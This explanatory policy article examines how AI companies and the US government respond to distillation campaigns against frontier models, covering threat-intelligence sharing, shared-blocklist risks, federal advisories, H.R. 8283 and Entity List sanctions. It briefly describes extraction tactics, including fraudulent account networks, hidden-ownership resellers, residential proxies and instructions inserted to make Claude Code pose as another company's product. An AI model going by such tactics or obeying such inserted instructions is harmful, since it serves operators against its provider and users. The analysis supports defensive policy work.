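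Companies need to take more care in sharing the contents of conversations than account details. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids the services it covers to disclose customers' communications, with an exception for disclosures needed to protect the provider's rights or property. How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. This would matter if Anthropic wanted to send another laboratory the passages that Zhipu's accounts had asked Claude to grade. Sending hashes of long passages would be safer, because such passages, unlike card numbers, are too varied for anyone to guess. The other laboratory would learn only whether its own model had produced the same text. A single changed word would prevent a match, so the companies would need to compare many short stretches.

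Contracts also limit what providers can share. Providers usually promise to keep business customers' data confidential, and they may be reluctant to rely on an exception when they aren't sure the customer did anything wrong. A company whose API key was stolen could reasonably complain if its name reached the provider's competitors on a list of suspected distillers. Under a zero-data-retention arrangement, the provider may have no conversation to share.

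### The dangers of a shared blocklist

Companies could avoid most of this trouble by sharing a list of customers to refuse. There is no public evidence that Forum members do this, but each new campaign makes the idea more tempting. A list is both appealing and dangerous because the receiving company can act on it quickly, without analysts.

When AI companies share flags on suspicious accounts, copied mistakes can look like confirmation. Suppose a provider is 100 times more likely to flag a campaign account than an innocent one, and one account in 2,000 belongs to a campaign. After one flag, the probability that the account belongs to a campaign is about 5 percent. If three providers flag the same customer independently, the probability rises to 99.8 percent, but if two of them copied the first, it stays at about 5 percent. Every shared entry therefore needs a record of who first made it and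 on what evidence, so that companies don't count a copied flag as new evidence.

Legitimate businesses could easily end up on such a list. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses, such as having a model grade answers or generate synthetic training data. A start-up that builds a small medical model might do both. If one provider wrongly lists it, the start-up could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini at once, and might well be left with the Chinese models that the list was meant to hold back.

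The mistake would be worse if the start-up also competed with the companies that kept the list. Those companies might not intend to exclude a rival. Each could honestly believe that a customer generating a lot of training data was breaking the rules, but would still benefit commercially if that belief was wrong. Having outsiders review entries that concern competitors would reduce this risk but slow the exchange down.

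Someone on the list would also have difficulty getting removed from it. US law lets consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, and the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. The Forum has not described a similar process for the information its members share. A customer could appeal to each provider separately, but the second provider may know only that the first objected to the customer, and the first may refuse to explain why for fear that an explanation would help distillers.

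Lawsuits are a poor substitute because they can take years. In 2006, an email marketing company called e360 Insight sued Spamhaus, whose blocklist many email services use, for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, which is based abroad, stopped defending the case, and the court awarded e360 $11.7 million. After five years of litigation, an appeals court cut this to $3 because e360 had failed to prove its losses. The outcome may well have been right, but a start-up that had lost its AI suppliers by mistake could hardly wait five years for a ruling.

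Companies would avoid many mistakes by sharing evidence with an expiry date, because each recipient would have to check its own records before acting and old suspicions would lapse. Some mistakes would remain, so when a provider clears a customer, it has to tell every company that received the original indicator. It can do this only if it recorded where the indicator went.

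## What governments share, recommend and can punish

Governments can read a shell company's bank records, question its owner and freeze its money. A provider can close an account but can't do any of these things. OpenAI and Anthropic both complained to the US government in 2026.

### What companies tell the government

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China in February. Its letter, quoted in Defense One (2026), described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" of OpenAI and other American laboratories. Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, five days after the period it covered ended. That committee handles export controls and sanctions, so its leaders could advance legislation in response.

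The letter argued for penalties as well as reporting facts. According to Uren, it warned that the campaign would help the Chinese military and help Chinese companies match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. It called the campaign "brazen" because it came weeks after the White House had promised to act against distillation. By Anthropic's own dates, though, the campaign began on 22 April, the day before that promise, so Alibaba did not start it in defiance of the White House, although it may have ignored the promise afterwards.

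Lawmakers and investigators need different information from a company. A senator deciding whether to support sanctions wants to know how large a campaign was and who ran it. An FBI analyst wants the payment records, proxy addresses and sign-up times to compare with other cases. Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to the authorities, but the public has seen little beyond the kind of summary lawmakers receive.

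Evidence sent to the FBI can do more harm to an innocent person than evidence sent to another AI company. If Anthropic mistakes a doctoral student's maths benchmark for model extraction, she may lose her account. If her name then ends up in a federal investigation, she might also have trouble getting a visa and never learn why.

### The four promises in NSTM-4

The White House made its promise in the Kratsios memo of 23 April, formally NSTM-4. The memo is a policy statement addressed to government departments, and it names no companies. It claims less about distillation than the agencies did in September. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memo says distilled models don't fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

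The memo contains four commitments, and the government has made uneven progress on them.

| Commitment | Public action since April | What the public record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tell AI companies about the tactics and actors involved | A June order to form partnerships with companies; the September advisory | Any account of what agencies told companies privately |
| Help companies coordinate with one another | The advisory urged them to share intelligence | The clearer antitrust guidance that the Frontier Model Forum asked for |
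| Develop best practices with industry | The advisory's recommendations | A detailed standard that companies can test themselves against |
| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | A formal protest to Beijing; public accusations against named companies | A penalty imposed for distillation |

The June order is the most specific follow-up to the first commitment. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to protect advanced AI from threats that include "malicious distillation attacks", and may involve sharing threat intelligence, testing models together and helping companies vet their staff. The deadline fell no later than 28 October. The order doesn't require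 the agencies to publish who took part, so outsiders may never learn whether they met it.

Intelligence agencies could be most useful where a provider lacks evidence. Anthropic says MiniMax runs a reseller through a shell company with undisclosed owners. Anthropic can see the reseller's accounts, but an agency might have bank records or intercepted messages that identify the people behind the company.

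The agency usually has to protect its source, which limits what the provider can do with the information. Suppose the NSA tells Anthropic that a reseller works for MiniMax but can't say how it knows. Anthropic can use this as a lead, look through the reseller's traffic and reach its own conclusion. If it repeats the NSA's judgement as its own finding, and the NSA later cites Anthropic as corroboration, the public will count one piece of evidence twice.

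### The September advisory as a way of sharing

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A. They wrote it mainly for American AI companies, but it also concerns cloud companies and aggregators. Anyone may read and share it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies take three immediate actions. The first is to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. The second is to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, which carries serious risks for customers who are misidentified. The third is to set up intelligence sharing that connects activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

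The third recommendation addresses the biggest gap in what a single company can see. But it depends on firms that compete with one another or earn more when customers send more requests, and advice alone doesn't change those incentives.

The agencies' advisory describes campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok together, which no company could have done by itself. Anthropic, for example, can describe only the campaigns against Claude. A company that sees only its own traffic could mistake an operator's switch to another route for the end of a campaign.

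A public warning also reaches companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. A provider with only two security engineers can use the advisory as a checklist. For example, it can search its logs for instructions like those the agencies say MiniMax inserted, which were meant to make Claude Code act as though it were a MiniMax product.

However, the operators can read the advisory too, so the agencies had good reason to leave out any indicator that still worked and send it to providers privately. The advisory's date errors also make it less useful, because investigators could search the wrong months of their logs.

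### A standard from NIST

A bill announced in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would turn such advice into formal guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Sponsored by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

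Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind. In his view, Chinese companies can copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, wait until American investment falters, and then spend the savings on overtaking. This is a guess about Beijing's intentions, and companies that can copy cheaply have the same incentive to do so even if Beijing has no such plan.

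A good standard could make providers' figures much easier to compare. NIST could tell providers whether to count all the traffic from a suspicious account or only the requests that fit an extraction pattern, and ask them to publish an error rate with each figure.

The bill defines an "entity of concern" as a foreign person or organisation headquartered in one of the four countries, or one acting under the direction of a company based there. NIST's director could also designate others. This definition would be hard to use for detection, because a provider looking at an anonymous account doesn't know where the user's employer is headquartered. NIST would do better to describe what an extraction campaign does, regardless of who runs it.

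The bill would also create a roundtable on using AI to defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Harrigan wants it to include independent security experts as well as the AI companies. A similar mix would be useful for defining distillation, since the leading laboratories would benefit from a definition that covered as many of their competitors' practices as possible.

### The planned information-sharing centre

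The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security and similar to the banks' FS-ISAC. In February 2026 the center still had no timeline.

The Action Plan described a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Even when it opens, the centre may not focus mainly on distillation. It might spend most of its time helping hospitals and utilities whose AI systems come under attack, and a hospital has little use for a list of accounts that collect Claude's reasoning.

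The centre could still be useful if it admitted cloud companies, aggregators and small developers. The Forum's agreement covers only its members, and NSPM-11 lets agencies choose their own partners. But wider membership would make leaks more likely, so the centre might have to share its most sensitive indicators only with a smaller group.

### How H.R. 8283 would work

The main proposal for penalties is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It sets out the following schedule, but a committee later amended the bill, so the details may have changed.

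| Time after the bill becomes law | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | State Department | Identifies foreign companies and people that extracted American models or supplied fraudulent accounts |
| 210 days | Commerce Department | Reports the findings to Congress and publishes best practices |
| 210 days | A committee of several departments | Votes on whether to restrict exports to certain companies |
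| Each year for three years | Commerce Department | Tells Congress about newly identified companies |
| Any time after a company is identified | President, through the State Department | May freeze property under US control |

In the first assessment, the government would have to say how the operators worked, which state bodies had helped them, where the account suppliers were, and how well different detection methods perform. The report to Congress would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The Commerce Department would also set up a confidential channel for AI companies to report campaigns.

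Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that this assessment is one of the bill's main strengths. Most public evidence comes from the companies that made the accusations, and it doesn't show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation. A government report could establish this case by case, so that officials could fit the penalty to the conduct. The argument is persuasive even to opponents of sanctions, if the report contains real evidence instead of just repeating the companies' conclusions.

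The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it had identified as conducting or directing attacks in the past year. Names could stay on its website for up to five years. The department could not reveal an AI company's confidential information without that company's permission. This would protect trade secrets and detection methods, but a company could also supply the evidence against a competitor and keep the competitor from seeing it.

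何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that critics fear the list would rely too much on disclosures by AI companies and want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. As introduced, the bill sets no standard of proof for the list and describes no way to appeal. A summary could omit staff names and detection methods but still include, for instance, the finding that investigators had traced 40 accounts to a company's employees through two independent kinds of record.

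### Who would count as an attacker

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised querying of a closed model to extract its capabilities and use them to develop or improve another model. The querying must also do one of three things: get around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions; use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials; or break terms that forbid training other models on the outputs.

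Any one of these conditions is enough, so the definition is very wide. A French start-up that paid for Claude under its own name and trained a rival model on the answers would be an attacker under the third condition. It would also be an "entity of concern", a label the bill applies to any foreign person or company that carries out such an attack, wherever it is based. An American company that did the same thing would not qualify, so the bill wouldn't apply to xAI, whose owner has admitted that it partly distilled OpenAI's models.

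何 reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The law would then no longer cover the French start-up, but it would still cover a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. This is a better definition for a law with such severe penalties. Without it, Congress would let private companies decide what conduct can lead to federal sanctions, because providers can change their terms of service whenever they like. Providers could still sue a customer who breached the terms without committing fraud.

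The definition may not cover a laboratory that only buys saved conversations, because the three conditions describe "such querying" and the buyer may never have queried anything. The bill has a separate category for "fraudulent account network providers", who knowingly give people in China and other listed countries access to models that the owner doesn't offer there. A Taobao reseller would fit that category even if all its customers were students. The bill exempts services that disguise a user's location to protect freedom of expression, but most transfer stations would struggle to qualify because they also sell model access.

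Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, their coordination, their focus on particular abilities, and how closely their timing matched another model's development. Detectors that use the same signs can mistake innocent benchmarking for extraction. For example, a university that runs a benchmark through ten accounts shortly before releasing its own small model would show every sign on the bill's list. To avoid treating this benchmarking as an attack, officials would have to ask what the university did with the answers.

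### An odd gap in the bill

The introduced text may contain a drafting mistake. The vote on restricting exports covers companies identified through routine monitoring after the first assessment. The assessment is due by day 180 and the vote by day 210. If the State Department used all of its time, the required vote would cover only companies identified in the 30 days between the two deadlines, and would skip those in the assessment.

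Perhaps Huizenga and Moolenaar wanted to give companies a chance to stop before the committee voted. Just Security reads the provision more broadly, as covering anyone identified through the whole process. The President's power to freeze property clearly covers both groups, and the committee of departments could also list companies under its existing powers. The amended version may have fixed the problem.

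### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill in April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists passage by the full House as pending. There is no clear sign of a Senate version. The unanimous vote shows that neither party wants to defend the campaigns, but members risked little by supporting the bill, because it lets the President decide whether to impose the harshest penalty.

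Just Security noted that Congress might attach the bill to its annual defence legislation. By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that legislation (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). H.R. 8283 had still not become law a month later, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

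### The Entity List

The US government can punish a foreign laboratory under existing law by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide the foreign companies and people on the list with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, including many foreign products with American parts or designs. Commerce often presumes that it will refuse the licence.

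A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides by majority vote which companies to add to the US Entity List. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or may do so. This standard is broad enough to cover distillation. A company can ask to be removed, but the committee must agree unanimously.

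A listing would make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to buy equipment and software, and it might scare off investors and foreign customers. It would not directly cut the laboratory off from Claude, which Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories.

Two of the companies Anthropic accused in September were already on the list. The Commerce Department added a SenseTime company in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If Anthropic is right, both went on to distil Claude, which counts against the idea that listing a laboratory will stop it distilling. But the two cases are a poor test of deterrence, because Commerce hadn't listed either company for distillation, so neither could expect to get off the list by giving it up. A company that is already listed also has less to lose.

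### Why the government held back

As of mid-October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It had come close to listing DeepSeek on the grounds that the company supported China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

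Weak evidence of distillation therefore probably doesn't explain the delay. If the committee had already approved listing DeepSeek on military grounds, more proof about fraudulent accounts would not have removed the diplomatic objection. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology issues, and quotes experts who called the reported pause a positive signal for US-China relations.

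In November the government did add an Alibaba subsidiary, the Singapore company Apex, to the Entity List, but over chips. It also listed the data-centre firm Megaspeed and five others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The rule includes no claim that any of them had done so. Alibaba said Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would fight the listing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*.

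The listing shows that concern about relations with China doesn't always prevent action against a Chinese company's subsidiary, at least outside China. It also shows how little the government has to prove in public. If a stated risk is enough in a case about chips, the committee could probably list Moonshot over distillation without publishing any logs.

### How much proof a penalty needs

| Action | Who decides | What they have to establish | How to reverse it |
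|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The provider | A breach of its terms | Appeal to the provider |
| Attackers list, in H.R. 8283 as introduced | State Department | That the company conducted or directed an attack; no standard of proof | No procedure given |
| Entity List | Committee of departments | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Petition and a unanimous vote |
| Criminal conviction | A jury, or a judge if the defendant pleads guilty | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Appeal to a higher court |

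The minimum evidence the law requires rises sharply only for a criminal conviction, but the harm from a mistake rises well before that. A customer wrongly banned from Claude can use another model, while a company wrongly placed on the Entity List may lose suppliers around the world, and its own customers may leave for fear of being listed next.

A government can decide how sure it should be before punishing a company by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. If punishing an innocent company does four times as much harm as failing to punish a guilty one, the government should be more than 80 percent sure, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) is 0.8. If it does nine times as much harm, the government should be more than 90 percent sure. The agencies said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. That would be too weak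 a basis for penalising Chinese officials under either threshold.

Xiaomi's dispute with the Pentagon shows the risk of acting on thin evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. A federal judge blocked the restrictions in March, and the Pentagon agreed to drop the designation in May. Xiaomi might well have lost if it had been challenging its placement on the Entity List, because Congress has exempted those decisions from most ordinary court review.

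That exemption makes public evidence more important, because a court is unlikely to test secret evidence. The evidence against Moonshot is probably strong enough to justify a serious government inquiry. Before imposing a penalty, officials should see the original records, get a response from the company, and have analysts who did not work on the accusation look for innocent explanations.

### Whether information sharing is too weak

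Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the four commitments were reasonable and would "make some difference", but he thought Chinese laboratories had too much to gain to stop. He compared the commitments to measures the United States had used, without success, during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft.

Just Security similarly argues that better defences won't persuade the laboratories to stop, because the benefits are large and the consequences of being caught are small. It recommends that the government start with the Entity List and hold harsher sanctions in reserve. It also favours discretionary sanctions over mandatory ones, because the President can then offer to hold off if a laboratory closes its accounts and makes promises that inspectors can verify.

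The decision to spare DeepSeek shows the weakness in this plan. Threatening penalties gives the government leverage only if the laboratories think it may impose them. If officials keep postponing penalties to protect trade talks, a company can reasonably conclude that it won't be punished while Washington wants a deal with Beijing. Mandatory sanctions would solve that problem, but they would also remove the reward for stopping.

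The critics may also have underestimated technical defences. If the anonymous account of Zhipu's delayed flagship model is right, better safeguards helped to slow a large laboratory without any sanctions. The account concerns only one model, though, and Zhipu released another, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

Uren preferred tighter controls on chips. He pointed out that DeepSeek had delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and had gone back to Nvidia's. On 19 November a new Commerce Department rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely, The Business Times reported.

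Chip controls have a practical advantage over penalties for distillation because the government doesn't have to prove who ran the fraudulent accounts. But this also makes them a poor way to discourage fraud, since a Chinese laboratory that has never used Claude faces the same limits as one that ran 5,000 fake accounts, and neither can escape them by changing its behavior. If distillation saves computing power, a chip shortage may even make it more attractive.

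### The costs for American companies

Penalties would also burden companies that have done nothing wrong. Just Security expects an Entity List designation to require American cloud companies, model platforms and API intermediaries to screen customers for links to the listed laboratory and its affiliates. A cloud company with a million customers would have to check them for the kind of hidden ownership that Anthropic says MiniMax used, and would still miss some cases.

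Freezing a laboratory's assets would go further, because it would prohibit most dealings with the laboratory. American firms have built products on Chinese open models, and lawyers would have to work out whether those firms could keep paying for support, hosting or licences. For example, a start-up that runs its customer service on a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would still have the copy if Moonshot were sanctioned, but might not be able to buy support for it. Just Security recommends general licences and time to wind down existing contracts, which would reduce the damage.

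Sanctions also fail to reach many of the extracted abilities that have already spread to other laboratories. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, found that other Chinese laboratories pick up these abilities through published methods and open models. Freezing Moonshot's assets would not affect another company that had already trained on its K3 model.

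FDD Action (2026), which backs H.R. 8283, argues that the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls, because a laboratory can distil an American model instead of training its own. But the bill would do so only if the threat of sanctions deters laboratories from distilling. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures, which could hurt American companies that sell in China even if the sanctions don't change Moonshot's behaviour.

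Governments may do better to start with the infrastructure that hides the operators. Uren notes that in 2024 the United States disrupted 911 S5, a criminal service that sold access to hijacked home computers. Anthropic says Alibaba's first pool of accounts also connected through home internet addresses, but doesn't say whether the households had agreed. Taking down a hijacked network protects its victims and makes campaigns more expensive, and investigators don't have to prove which laboratory was using it. The effect on any one campaign might be brief, because operators can rent connections elsewhere.

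Governments could also prosecute individuals for using stolen cards or API keys, which needs no new definition of distillation. Most of the defendants would be in China and out of reach, but some could be arrested when they travel. In April, Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese man arrested on holiday in Milan, to the United States, which accuses him of belonging to a hacking group. In an indictment, prosecutors would also have to set out their allegations in far more detail than the advisory does.

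### What allied governments have done

The US government has asked its allies for help countering distillation, but there is little public sign that they have helped. In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. In June, NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI more generally.

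The September advisory says the response should include allied nations, but only the three American agencies wrote it. Allies have been more willing to join warnings about conventional hacking. On 23 April, the day Kratsios issued NSTM-4, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several countries published a joint warning about the networks of hijacked devices that Chinese hackers use.

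Allied governments may be more cautious about distillation because it mainly costs American companies money. Businesses in allied countries benefit from cheap Chinese models, and under the definition in H.R. 8283, a European or Japanese start-up could count as an attacker for breaking an American company's terms. Allied governments would find it easier to support the narrower definition, which requires account fraud.

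Some governments have responded to the related restrictions on chips. The Business Times reported that Malaysia planned to alert its data centres to companies on the American blacklist. This plan doesn't commit Malaysia to investigating fraudulent accounts.

Foreign help would be most useful in such investigations. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If their connections really ran through those countries, the police there could ask proxy companies to identify who had rented the connections and phone companies to identify who had bought the numbers. Anthropic can ask the same questions, but the companies don't have to answer.
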